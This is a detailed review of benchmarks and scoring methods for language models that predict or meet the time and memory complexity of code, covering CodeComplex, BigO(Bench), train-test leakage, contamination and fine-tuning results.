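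Recognising the problem is an even better shortcut. Baik and colleagues list how many problems supply the Java programs in each of the seven classes, from 10 for logarithmic to 94 for linear. These counts add up to 278, but the Java half has only 269 problems, so at most nine have solutions in more than one class. For each of the other 260 or more, all solutions have the same label, so a model that recognises the problem doesn't need to analyse the solution. In Python the counts add up to 337 for 277 problems, so at most 60 have solutions in more than one class.

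A balanced mix of classes also differs from the mix a developer would meet. A quarter of the Java programs in CodeComplex are cubic or exponential, compared with 4.5% of the C++ programs in TASTY. Suppose a model recognises 90% of quadratic programs and mistakes 5% of linear programs for quadratic ones. On 100 programs of each kind, it answers "quadratic" 95 times and is right 90 times, or 95% of the time. On a code base with 1,000 linear programs and 100 quadratic ones, the same model answers "quadratic" 140 times and is right 90 times, or 64% of the time.

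BigO(Bench)'s 38% isn't a better estimate of the mix in ordinary software, because it depends on which contest problems attract many Python solutions. Publishing how often a model confuses each pair of classes would help most in practice, because developers could apply those rates to the mix in their own code.

### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of programs for which the model gives the right class. Macro F1 gives every class the same weight, however many programs it has. For each class, it combines precision, the share of the model's answers naming that class that are right, with recall, the share of the class's programs that the model labels correctly.

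F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of F1 over all classes. A model that always answers "linear" on CoRCoD has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.411 for the linear class, so its F1 for that class is 0.58. Its F1 is 0 for the other four classes, so its macro F1 is 0.58 / 5, or about 12%. With seven classes of equal size, a model that always gives the same answer has a macro F1 of 3.6%.

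A model that always guesses the same class therefore gets a low macro F1, even on an unbalanced dataset. But a model that only counts loops can avoid a low score, because it classifies some programs correctly in several classes.

### Partial credit and the HC-Score

Baik and colleagues call their score with partial credit the Hierarchy Complexity Score, or HC-Score. For N programs, with pᵢ and rᵢ as the positions of the predicted and correct classes for program i, the plain version is:

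HC = (1/N) × Σ (1 − |pᵢ − rᵢ| / 7)

A windowed version cuts off the credit sooner:

HC_w = (1/N) × Σ max(0, 1 − |pᵢ − rᵢ| / w)

With a window of w = 2, an answer one class away from the correct one scores 1/2 instead of 6/7, and an answer two classes away scores 0.

These formulas are from the published 2025 paper. The December 2024 preprint by Baik and colleagues omits the "1 −" from the plain formula. This is almost certainly a misprint, since a perfect model would then score 0, but anyone who copied the formula from the preprint would rank models backwards.

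A model can get a high plain score by giving the same answer every time. Suppose the seven classes are equally common and a model always answers "n log n", the middle class. Its distances from the correct classes are 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 12, so its HC-Score is 1 − 12/(7 × 7), or 75.5%. With a window of 2, it gets 1 for the middle class, 1/2 for each of the two neighbouring classes and 0 for the rest, so its score is 2/7, or 28.6%.

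| | Accuracy | HC-Score | HC-Score, window of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random class | 14.3% | 67.3% | 26.5% |
| Always "n log n" | 14.3% | 75.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 34.0% | 80.2% | 50.2% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 56.9% | 88.6% | 70.1% |

Gemini Pro's 80.2% is less than five points above what a model can get by giving the same answer for every program. Some classifiers score lower than this constant guess. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that Baik and colleagues trained on program features, had an HC-Score of 71.9% on Java, although its macro F1 of 24.3% was far above the constant guess's 3.6%. The windowed score separates models from the constant guess much better, so it is the more useful of the two.

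The scores give little support to Baik and colleagues' suggestion that language models gain from partial credit because they analyse parts of a program correctly and so land near the right class. With the credit for correct answers subtracted, ChatGPT 4.0's wrong answers averaged 0.74 each. A model that always answers "n log n" averages 0.71 on its wrong answers, and random wrong answers would average 0.62. ChatGPT's mistakes are therefore closer to the right class than random ones, but a model can do nearly as well by staying near the middle of the scale.

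One of the printed responses does look like partly successful reasoning. It states that the program runs a binary search once, that this takes logarithmic time and that the rest is constant, but then concludes that the program is linear. It earns 6/7, but so would a model that answered "linear" only because it saw a loop.

The score also treats the gaps between neighbouring classes as equal. For n = 50, going from n to n log₂ n multiplies the number of steps by less than six, whereas going from n³ to 2ⁿ raises it from 125,000 to about 10¹⁵. Confusing cubic with exponential lowers a model's score no more than confusing linear with n log n, even though it's a far more serious mistake for a developer.

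### One class against the rest

In an appendix, Baik and colleagues give a separate accuracy for each class and each open model. Many of these figures are near 86%, even for models that got almost nothing right. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B has an overall accuracy of 4.0%, but its accuracies for the seven classes range from 80.2% to 90.6%.

The figures make sense if each one is the accuracy on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program is cubic. When the seven classes are equally common, six in seven programs are not cubic, so always answering "no" is right 85.7% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B averages 85.6% across the classes. Llama 3.1 70B, which chose the right class for 44.2% of programs, averages 84.5%.

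The better model has the lower average because this measure counts a wrong answer as two errors and an unreadable answer as one. If a model answers "linear" for a cubic program, it makes one error on the question about cubic programs and another on the question about linear programs. If it gives no readable answer, it makes only the first error, so it can do better than if it had answered wrongly.

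### Answers that a script cannot read

Baik and colleagues say that Google's Gemma2-27B did badly because it often failed to answer in the JSON format that the prompt requires, whereas the smaller Gemma2-9B ignored the format and scored higher. They don't report how many answers were unreadable, but the class accuracies allow an estimate.

For Gemma2-27B, the errors on the seven yes-or-no questions add up to 96.3 per 100 programs. The model failed to give the right class for 86.8 of those programs, and each failure accounts for one error. The remaining 9.5 errors must come from readable wrong answers, since only these produce a second error. Together with the 13.2 correct answers, that makes about 23 readable answers per 100 programs, of which 58% were correct. The same calculation for other models gives:

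| Model | Published accuracy | Readable answers (estimate) | Accuracy on readable answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 13.2% | 23% | 58% |
| Gemma2-9B | 41.1% | 89% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.0% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2-7B | 33.6% | 96% | 35% |

Qwen2.5-14B's HC-Score of 6.6% is further evidence that most of its answers were unreadable, because even the worst readable answer, six classes away from the correct one, earns 1/7, or 14.3%.

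Gemma2-27B outscores the other Gemma model when only readable answers count, so its published accuracy of 13.2% is no evidence that it is worse at analysing programs. This doesn't show that it is better, because it may have followed the answer format mostly on easy programs. Training on CodeComplex also teaches the format, which must explain part of Qwen2.5-14B's rise from 4.0% to 91.9%.

Unreadable answers can also make models seem to differ in reasoning. Baik and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 has a better F1 score than Qwen2 but a worse HC-Score, and they connect this with models that reason well until the final step. For the two 7B models, answer format is a simpler explanation. About a third of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were unreadable and received no partial credit, while Qwen2-7B received some credit for nearly every wrong answer.

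For one model, OpenAI's o1-mini, Chambon and colleagues instead discarded the many empty answers and scored only the rest. They describe the resulting score as an optimistic upper bound. If a model leaves 20% of its answers empty and gets 60% of the others right, its accuracy is 48% when empty answers count as wrong and 60% when they are excluded. Reporting the share of empty answers would let readers calculate both scores.

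BigO(Bench) also lets models write a formula instead of choosing from a list, so they aren't told which classes are possible. A script then allows for differences in notation, so that O(m·n) and O(n·m) count as the same answer, but an answer can still fail because the script can't interpret it.

### Pass@1, Best@1 and All@1

BigO(Bench) deals with uneven classes partly through its scoring, which relies on every test problem having solutions in more than one class. Chambon and colleagues collect 20 answers for one solution from each class and calculate three scores:

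- Pass@1 is the share of correct answers, averaged first over the classes within each problem and then over the problems.
- Best@1 is the share of correct answers for only the most efficient class of each problem.
- All@1 counts an attempt at a problem as correct only if the answers for all its classes are correct.

The "1" means that a model gets one try. With k tries, the score would be the chance that at least one succeeds.

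Take a problem with one linear and one quadratic solution. A model that always answers O(n) gets 50% on Pass@1, 100% on Best@1 and 0% on All@1. Chambon and colleagues use this constant guess as their baseline, with the following results over the whole test sets:

| Always O(n) | Pass@1 | Best@1 | All@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 39.5% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Memory | 45.4% | 50.3% | 0.0% |

For time complexity, Best@1 is the weakest evidence that a model analyzes the code, because the most efficient solution is linear for 68.5% of the problems. Four of the 14 models that Chambon and colleagues tested scored lower on it than they would have by always answering O(n). Pass@1 has a similar weakness for memory use, where always answering O(n) would score 45.4% and 12 of the 14 models scored below that. Those 12 still had some success on All@1, so they weren't guessing O(n) every time.

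Only All@1 gives no credit for guessing the same class every time, since no single answer can be right for two different classes. It also gives no credit to a model that recognises the problem and repeats the usual complexity for that problem. The Java half of CodeComplex couldn't be scored this way, because at most nine of its problems have solutions in more than one class.

A model can still earn credit on All@1 by counting loops. If the linear solution has one loop and the quadratic solution has a loop inside a loop, counting loops gives the right answer for both. To rule that out, the test would also need pairs whose loops look alike but whose complexities differ, such as the two versions of `longest_run`.

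All@1 scores are also low partly because a model must be right on every solution to a problem. The test problems have about two classes each, so a model that is right 60% of the time on each solution, independently, would get 36%. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, a model that reasons at length before answering, had a Pass@1 of 64.2% on time complexity. Squaring this gives 41.2%, close to its All@1 of 41.4%. On memory use, squaring its Pass@1 of 44.4% gives about 19.7%, but its All@1 was only 10.4%. A gap like this would arise if the model often gave the same answer for both solutions to a problem, getting one right and the other wrong.

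## Separating training data from test data

Recognising the problem can raise a model's accuracy and macro F1, the main scores on CodeComplex, though not its All@1. How much it helps depends on how Baik and colleagues divided the programs between training and testing.

A random split shuffles all the solutions and sets some aside for testing. If 70 people solved a problem, a 9-to-1 random split puts about 63 of their programs in the training set and 7 in the test set. A problem split keeps all 70 in the same set, so the test set contains only problems that are absent from the training set.

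### What a lookup table would score

A program that can tell which problem a solution belongs to could answer with the most common label among that problem's training solutions, without counting loops. The number of problems that each CodeComplex class draws its solutions from shows how well this could work.

| Class | Java problems | Java programs per problem | Python problems | Python programs per problem |
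|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(1) | 38 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| O(log n) | 10 | 70 | 22 | 30 |
| O(n) | 94 | 8 | 104 | 8 |
| O(n log n) | 60 | 12 | 63 | 13 |
| O(n²) | 12 | 64 | 16 | 41 |
| O(n³) | 41 | 15 | 46 | 13 |
| Exponential | 23 | 26 | 36 | 15 |
| Sum over classes | 278 | | 337 | |
| Different problems | 269 | 18 | 277 | 18 |

Under a random split, the lookup would almost always find the problem. If a problem has k solutions, the chance that a test solution has no companion in the training set is about 0.1^(k−1), which is 1% for three solutions and practically zero for 18. The only substantial exceptions are problems with a single solution, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of landing in the test set. Even if all 269 Java problems were such exceptions, they would affect only about 27 of the 490 Java test programs.

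The label would usually be right too, since at most 9 of the Java problems and 60 of the Python ones have solutions in more than one class. If these mixed problems have an average number of solutions, split evenly between two classes (the worst case for a lookup with two classes), they contain about 164 Java programs and 1,060 Python programs. The lookup would get half of these wrong, so its accuracy would be 98% in Java and 89% in Python. The average over both languages is about 94%, slightly above the 92.9% of the best model that Baik and colleagues trained. The estimate would be lower if the mixed problems had unusually many solutions. For example, if each of the nine Java problems had 70 solutions, Java accuracy would be about 94%.

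If the data were split by problem, the same lookup would find no matches and could only predict the most common class, which is correct for 16% of the Java programs and 17% of the Python programs.

A model doesn't see the problem's name, but the code often identifies the problem. Contest solutions must print exactly what the problem requires. One of the Java programs in the CodeComplex paper prints "odd" or "even" for each query, and another prints lines that begin with "?" and "!". Other accepted solutions to those problems, in Java or Python, must print the same things. Baik and colleagues list "unintended biases towards problem-specific information" among the dataset's limitations.

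### Two sets of scores for the same models

The December 2024 paper and its published version both describe a 9-to-1 split without mentioning whether it kept solutions to the same problem together. However, the paper contains two very different sets of scores for the same models. The table compares the macro F1 from the paper's main results with the accuracy on cleaned programs from its appendix, both in per cent.

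| Model | Java, main (F1) | Java, appendix (accuracy) | Python, main (F1) | Python, appendix (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 44.4 | 48.6 | 37.3 | 38.8 |
| Random forest | 41.9 | 43.9 | 40.0 | 40.8 |
| CodeBERT | 77.3 | 60.5 | 73.3 | 51.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 85.5 | 60.4 | 80.8 | 58.1 |
| UniXcoder | 86.5 | 57.7 | 85.4 | 55.0 |
| PLBART | 85.3 | 62.1 | 77.2 | 54.0 |
| CodeT5 | 82.4 | 60.7 | 75.5 | 48.9 |
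| CodeT5+ | 85.8 | 58.0 | 78.2 | 49.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 52.7 | 53.7 |

The choice of measure can't explain the difference. Macro F1 and accuracy are usually close when the classes are similar in size, and they are close here for the decision tree, the random forest and ChatGPT. Only the six small language models trained on program text score much higher in the main results, by 17 to 29 points on Java and 22 to 30 on Python.

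This pattern would appear if the main results used a random split and the appendix used a split by problem. ChatGPT was not trained on CodeComplex, so the split does not affect its score. The decision tree takes only counts as input, such as the number of loops, and these make it hard to identify which problem a program solves.

The paper's history makes this explanation more plausible. The first version, from January 2024, used both kinds of split. The "CCmp" column in its results reappears almost unchanged in the later appendix as accuracy before the removal of unused code, so "CCmp" probably refers to programs before cleaning. "CCmp+" may refer to the same programs after cleaning, but the match doesn't confirm that or show which split either column used. The team may also have changed how it trained the six models between the two sets of experiments, which would likewise affect only those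 models.

If the split is the cause, it also changes which model scores highest. UniXcoder ranks first of the six models on Java in the main results and last in the appendix.

Even then, lookup would not explain the whole gap, because new problems can require kinds of analysis that the training programs never needed. A more direct test would use a problem whose training solutions all run in linear time and ask the trained model about a quadratic-time solution. A model that had only learned which complexity goes with the problem would answer "linear".

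Splitting by problem makes scores less precise. A test set containing a tenth of the Java problems would have 27, of which about one would be logarithmic, so the score for that class would depend on a single problem. If a model tends to get all the solutions to a problem right or all of them wrong, the standard error of a 60% score is about 9 points with 27 problems, compared with 2 points for 490 independent programs. Repeating the split until every problem has been in the test set once would help, but ten logarithmic problems would still be a small sample.

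### Three explanations for the gains from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Baik and colleagues fine-tuned 14 open models on CodeComplex with a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the models. The middle column gives estimated accuracy on readable answers, calculated from the class-by-class figures in the same way as for Gemma2-27B.

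| Model | Before | Before, readable answers only | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2 | 45 | 92.9 |
| Mistral 12B | 42.3 | 47 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 32 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.2 | 20 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.4 | 18 | 88.6 |

The models could have learned the answer format and the labelling conventions, the individual problems, or how to analyse programs.

Answer format explains little of the gain for Llama 3.1 70B, since about 97% of its answers were already readable. It explains more of the gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B, because only about 8% of that model's answers were readable. But if the rest had been readable and as accurate as those 8%, the model would have scored about 18%, so format leaves about 70 points of the gain unexplained.

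Annotation conventions, such as counting a table's entries instead of its rows, affect only some programs. They could add a few points to a score or considerably more, but Baik and colleagues report no experiment that measures the effect. One way to measure it would be to put the full annotation rules in the prompt of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

If the split was random, learning the problems could account for almost all of the remaining gain. The small differences between the fine-tuned models also fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 70B was about 28 points ahead of Qwen2.5-1.5B on readable answers before training, but only 4 points ahead afterwards. It is more plausible that the small model memorised which labels go with a few hundred problems than that it learned to analyse programs almost as well as a model 47 times its size.

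Some of what the models learned probably applies to new problems. If the appendix accuracies come from a problem split, the six small language models classified 58–62% of Java programs correctly on problems they had not trained on, 9 to 14 percentage points more than the decision tree. Their advantage could come from analysing the programs or from using a better set of surface features. The paper has no problem-split scores for the larger models, so Llama's score of 92.9% is weak evidence that fine-tuning taught it to analyse programs.

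### Fine-tuning where lookup doesn't help

Chambon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 20,000 solutions to 2,000 problems from BigO(Bench), with ten solutions for each complexity class of a problem. Training went through these examples ten times. The table gives the resulting All@1 scores in per cent.

| Version of the model | Time complexity | Memory use |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 33.8 | 11.9 |
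| A few examples in the prompt | 33.6 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuned on time complexity | 36.5 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuned on memory use | 9.0 | 14.0 |

Fine-tuning on time complexity added only 2.7 points. Learning one label per problem can't raise All@1, even if the same problems appeared in training.

All@1 is stricter than accuracy, so the gain isn't directly comparable with the 49 points on CodeComplex. With two solutions per problem and independent answers, 33.8% and 36.5% on All@1 correspond to about 58% and 60% accuracy on single solutions, a gain of only about two points. Errors in the measured labels also limit the score, but they don't explain why it is so low. If a perfect model matched 84% of the labels, it would get about 71% on All@1.

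The bottom row is harder to explain if the model learned to analyze code. Training on memory use cut the time score from 33.8% to 9.0%, although both tasks require working out how loops and data structures grow with the input. The model may have learned which answers are common for memory use and then given them for time as well. Chambon and colleagues conclude that standard fine-tuning doesn't teach this kind of reasoning effectively. Training on worked explanations might be more effective than training on final labels.

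### Transfer to another dataset

Testing a model on a dataset it wasn't trained on also keeps it from benefiting from problems it learned in training. Baik and colleagues propose this as future work, using CoRCoD and programs from GeeksforGeeks as test data.

Using CoRCoD to test a model trained on CodeComplex would require removing the 317 programs that CodeComplex reuses, along with any of the other 612 or so that solve a CodeComplex problem. The two datasets also use different conventions to label programs with several inputs, so a model that learned CodeComplex's convention would lose points on CoRCoD even if its analysis was sound. Researchers would therefore need to check the errors by hand before attributing a fall in accuracy to poor generalisation.

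*Advanced code time complexity prediction approach using contrastive learning* (2025) describes tests of a training method within a dataset, across datasets and across programming languages. The method pulls together the model's internal representations of programs with similar complexities, using each problem's description and one reference solution as fixed points. It improved on standard training by an average of 12.54%, with gains in all three kinds of test.

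The gains across datasets are the most informative, because grouping solutions around a problem description could also teach a model to recognise problems, which would help within one dataset. But an improvement over standard training doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses on new data. The tests across languages are also harder to interpret, because CodeComplex's Java and Python solutions both come from Codeforces, so a model trained on Java may be tested on Python solutions to the same problems.

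### Contamination before any fine-tuning

A careful split controls only the researchers' own training. A model's pretraining data may already include the test programs or discussions of them, which is called contamination. Competitors' solutions are public, and so are tutorials that explain the intended method, like the one that describes the O(n log n) solution to the coin problem.

A solution on its own doesn't contain the label, but a tutorial may state the complexity of the standard solution, so contamination should help most with the fastest class of each problem. All 14 models that Chambon and colleagues tested on time complexity scored higher on the fastest class than on average, but this isn't evidence of contamination, because always answering O(n) produces the same pattern.

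Chambon and colleagues consider contamination a real possibility and note that the models had probably seen solutions of every complexity class for these problems. The models still scored low, so such exposure doesn't make the task easy, but we can't tell from these scores how much lower they would be without it.

When a dataset includes problems published after a model's training cutoff (the date its pretraining data ends), researchers can compare the model's accuracy on problems from before and after that date. Lower accuracy on the later problems suggests that the model had relied on familiar material. CodeComplex and BigO(Bench) don't allow this comparison because their programs come from contests held before the models' cutoffs.

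### Familiar programs and edited ones

*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison for a different task, predicting a program's output for a given input. It uses LeetCode contest solutions from before and after the cutoffs of ten models, and 112 common list functions, such as searching and sorting, written by GPT-4o.

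Yang and colleagues also edited each program by making one small change, such as `<` to `<=` or 1 to 0. Among the edits that changed the output for the chosen input, they picked the one whose executed lines most closely matched the original's. A model that had memorised the original would tend to give the original's output for the edited program. They call this reversion. The table shows results in per cent for four of the models.

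| | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common functions, original | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Common functions, edited | 37.3 | 80.1 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| Reversion on edited functions | 54.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| LeetCode before cutoff, original | 46.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| LeetCode after cutoff, original | 34.5 | 89.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| LeetCode after cutoff, edited | 25.5 | 79.6 | 98.5 | 99.9 |

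DeepSeek-Coder, a 2023 model, gave the original function's output for more than half of the edited functions. A third set of programs helps rule out that editing simply makes programs harder. Yang and colleagues generated these programs at random from a small list-processing language, so the models are unlikely to have seen them. On this set, DeepSeek-Coder got 45.8% of the original programs and 45.5% of the edited versions right.

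GPT-4o's results show why choosing problems by date is not enough to separate training data from test data. Its score fell by less than two points on problems from after its training cutoff, which suggests little memorisation. But editing the solutions to those same problems lowered its score by almost ten points. Yang and colleagues suggest that new contest programs still contain common patterns, which a model can recognise without having seen the exact program.

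The two reasoning models in the table, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, date from January 2025 and did almost equally well on familiar and unfamiliar code. They still distinguished between the two. When Yang and colleagues showed o3-mini both versions of a common function and asked which it was more confident about, it chose the original 97.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that reasoning models can follow an unfamiliar program on one input, but weaker evidence about time complexity, because tracing a program on a short list doesn't require finding its worst case. Most of these edits would also leave the complexity class unchanged. An equivalent test for complexity would edit a familiar program so that its class changes, then count how often a model still gives the original label.

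### New problems instead of new programs

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniCode*, used a language model to produce variants of existing contest problems and asked models to write solutions. They report an average fall in performance of 31.2%. Models did fairly well when only the story around a problem changed, but much worse when the variant altered the rules, allowed larger inputs or combined several techniques.

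In one example, the original problem is to find the subset with the largest product in a list of fewer than 13 numbers. Trying every subset is fast enough, since there are at most 4,096. The variant allows 200 numbers, and the subset must contain exactly K of them. Some models still tried every combination, and for K = 100 there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸. For a list of N numbers, a solution that builds up the answer in a table needs on the order of N·K steps, or 20,000 here. Zheng and colleagues use the term "seed-problem regression" for cases where a model falls back on a method that suited the original problem.

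However, the 31.2% does not measure memorisation, because combining two techniques makes a problem harder even for someone who has never seen either, and larger inputs can require a better algorithm. In one comparison, Zheng and colleagues also started from problems on which models had previously excelled, so scores would probably have fallen somewhat on any new set. Changing a problem's story is a cleaner control because the required algorithm stays the same, and scores fell less under those changes.

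Writing slow code also doesn't show that a model can't recognise it, since a model might write a program that tries every combination and still correctly classify it as exponential. To test recognition on new material, researchers could take solutions to contests held after a model's training cutoff, label their time complexity with the BigO(Bench) measuring tool and keep only the problems with solutions in several complexity classes.

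## What models have scored since 2022

Published scores for complexity prediction come from different test programs, prompts and measures, so a higher score in a later paper may only mean that the test was easier. The most informative comparisons are between models in the same experiment.

### Copilot and GPT-4

In about 2023, Siddiq, Samee and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, on 768 Java programs from the forerunner of CodeComplex (*Zero-shot Prompting for Code Complexity Prediction Using GitHub Copilot*). They typed the comment `// Complexity:` below the code and read what Copilot suggested next. Its first suggestion was right for 45.4% of the programs. Copilot offered up to ten suggestions per program, and at least one was right for 56.4% of the programs, which is low given that there are only seven complexity classes.

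Siddiq and colleagues point out that Copilot got 69.6% of the linear programs right, more than any of the trained models they compared it with. But Copilot answered "linear" for 247 of the 768 programs, and only 71 of those were linear.

Baik and colleagues tested GPT-4 on CodeComplex in February 2024 and measured an accuracy of 56.9%. GPT-4 scored higher than Copilot, but the difference is hard to interpret because Copilot's prompt didn't list the seven complexity classes and its test had no Python programs.

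### Training on a few labels

Expert labels are expensive, so Hahn, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *TCProF*, tried to train small models with only five or ten labelled programs per class. The rest of the training set had no labels. Their method, TCProF, works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 writes altered copies of the labelled programs, by translating them into another programming language and back or by exchanging `for` and `while` loops. Both are meant to be label-preserving changes.
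2. One small model trains on the originals and another on the copies.
3. Each model labels unlabelled programs for the other to train on, provided its confidence is at least 0.7.
4. Where the confidence is lower, a rule-based program supplies the label. It counts loops and recursive calls and looks for sorting and binary search.
5. The models train again on the enlarged sets, and the cycle repeats.

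The baseline is self-training, in which one model adds its own confident answers to its training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its first three rows are for the small language model UniXcoder.

| | CodeComplex (Java) | CodeComplex (Python) | CoRCoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training, 10 labels per class | 31.8 | 41.0 | 45.6 |
| TCProF, 10 labels per class | 53.9 | 70.3 | 63.2 |
| Ordinary training on all labels | 46.8 | 68.4 | 77.5 |
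| GPT-4, five-shot prompt | 64.0 | 53.0 | 78.9 |

TCProF gained 18 to 29 points over self-training. Part of that gain came from its rule-based program, which raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points when it alone was added to self-training. The program relies on loop counts and familiar patterns, so UniXcoder may have learned to rely on the same surface features.

On CodeComplex, UniXcoder scored higher when trained with 70 labels per language than with all of them, by seven points on Java. If no problem appeared in both the training and test sets, training on every label may have taught the model to recognise problems that weren't in the test. UniXcoder also scored far lower with ordinary training here than in the main CodeComplex results, which fits that explanation.

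### Predicting complexity on BigO(Bench)

Chambon and colleagues tested 14 models, some of which reason at length before they answer. The next table gives the scores of seven of them in per cent. The "correct program" column shows the share of attempted solutions that passed all the tests when no time complexity was required. The last column shows scores for writing programs with a required time complexity.

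| Model | Reasons at length | Correct program | Time, Pass@1 | Time, All@1 | Memory, All@1 | Required time, All@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | Yes | 70.1 | 64.2 | 41.4 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron-Ultra 253B | Yes | 80.0 | 63.1 | 41.1 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 70.0 | 61.3 | 39.0 | 15.1 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 37.7 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | No | 30.5 | 58.5 | 34.9 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
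| GPT-4o | No | 51.0 | 57.7 | 33.1 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 61.7 | 48.7 | 23.0 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B had the best scores for predicting time complexity. It wrote correct programs almost twice as often as Gemma, the best model that doesn't reason at length, but its prediction scores were only 3.4 points higher on Pass@1 and 3.8 on All@1. Llama 4 Scout also wrote far more correct programs than Gemma but was much worse at classifying programs by time complexity. A model that can write a working program can't necessarily predict how its running time grows.

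Chambon and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do worse on tasks that their training did not reward. Training can reward a program for passing contest tests, but no comparable check exists for a stated complexity class. The results are consistent with this explanation, but other differences between the models, such as their pretraining data, could also matter.

Memory use was harder for every model. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron-Ultra and o1-mini scored below Qwen2.5-Coder on it. Chambon and colleagues say that reasoning models overthink memory use and misunderstand "extra" memory, which excludes the memory that holds the input. Not all reasoning models share this weakness, since Qwen3 32B, which also reasons at length, had the best memory score.

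### Writing programs of a required complexity

BigO(Bench) also gives models a problem and a time complexity that some human solution achieves. The model must write a program that passes the tests and has that complexity when the tool measures it. The best All@1 score was 6.5% for time and 5.6% for memory.

These scores are low mainly because the task includes the slower complexity classes. Nemotron-Ultra succeeded in 51.8% of attempts at each problem's fastest class, but only 33.5% when all classes count equally. With two classes per problem, that implies a success rate of about 15% on the slower one.

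A model should easily be able to turn a linear solution into an O(n log n) one by adding a sort whose result is never used. Chambon and colleagues found that models don't do this, and they doubt that the models understand that they could. But the same models could recognise the slower classes when asked to classify existing solutions. Training may have biased them strongly towards writing efficient code, so their low All@1 scores are weak evidence that they can't analyse slow programs.

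Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on solutions with their time complexities lowered its All@1 for writing code from 3.1% to 1.2%. Asking for the fastest possible program within the required complexity class also lowered All@1, by a relative 12% on average.

When models produced a program in the right complexity class, it was often fast. Chambon and colleagues compared each model's best program out of 20 attempts with human solutions of the same complexity, using the coefficient of the fitted curve. On problems that six leading models had all solved at least once, Qwen3 32B's programs beat 79.6% of the human ones. Over all problems the figure was 44.0%, because problems without a correct program counted as zero.

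### Training on execution traces

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict what programs do as they run. Its training data includes traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Each trace alternates between the line that runs next and the values of the local variables, so the model learns how each line changes them. This should help it count steps on one input, but predicting a complexity class also requires working out how the count changes as the input grows.

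On BigO(Bench), CWM had the highest All@1 for time prediction among the models the team compared, but it was weaker on memory. The time result is encouraging for training on traces, though familiarity with the problems may have contributed. The team also traced about 33,000 programs that Llama 3.1 had written for problems in the CodeContests training set, the source of BigO(Bench)'s test problems. The traces contain no complexity labels, so they would not have revealed the answers. Comparing CWM with the same model trained without traces, on problems absent from both versions' training data, would show how much the traces help.

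### A debate between specialists

Different models do well on different complexity classes. On a sample of Java programs from CodeComplex, the small model Ministral classified 70% of the O(n log n) programs correctly and none of the cubic ones. Hahn, Lim and Han (2025), in *MEC3O*, used such differences to combine small open models without training any of them. They tested seven candidates with 7 to 8 billion parameters on labelled programs outside the test set. For each class, they chose the best candidate as the specialist and gave it instructions about that class, and one model could be the specialist for several classes.

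For each test program, every specialist gives a class and an explanation, then reads the others' answers. It can change its mind, unless it has already chosen its own class. The final answer is the class with the highest total:

score(c) = Σ (role weight × confidence), summed over the specialists that chose c.

The role weight is larger when a specialist votes for its own class. Suppose such votes count double, and the logarithmic specialist answers "logarithmic" with confidence 0.7 while the quadratic and cubic specialists both answer "linear" with confidence 0.6. "Logarithmic" then wins by 1.4 to 1.2, although a simple majority would choose "linear".

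MEC3O averaged 59.3% accuracy over Java and Python, compared with 51.1% for a single model with a plain prompt and 55.9% for the best earlier debate method. Hahn and colleagues describe the gain over all baselines as at least 10%, but the relative gain over the best debate methods was 6% in accuracy (3.4 points) and 10% in macro F1 (5.4 points). Assigning specialists added 3.6 points of accuracy to a debate with majority voting, and the weights added another 2.0.

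GPT-4o was more accurate than the whole panel, at 66.4%. GPT-4o-mini was also slightly more accurate than MEC3O, at 60.5%, but had a lower macro F1. On Java, its macro F1 was nine points below its accuracy, which is odd for classes of similar size. This can happen if the scoring script treats unreadable answers as an eighth class with an F1 of 0, so accuracy is the safer comparison.

### Models released in 2026

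*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) measures whether models choose a suitable algorithm when a familiar problem changes. One change adds updates to a problem about sums over parts of a list, so precomputed totals no longer work. Another raises the input limit until a quadratic solution is too slow. The score is the share of programs that are correct and have the required time complexity. GPT-5.4's score fell from 85.2% on the original problems to 54.1% on the changed ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 77.7% to 60.9%.

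These percentages are not comparable with the 6.5% on BigO(Bench), because AlgoBench never asks for a deliberately slower program. They may also be unreliable. The two models each attempted only 52 problems, and Claude's 60.9% is higher than the 56.5% of its programs that Song and colleagues report as correct, which is impossible if both figures describe the same programs.

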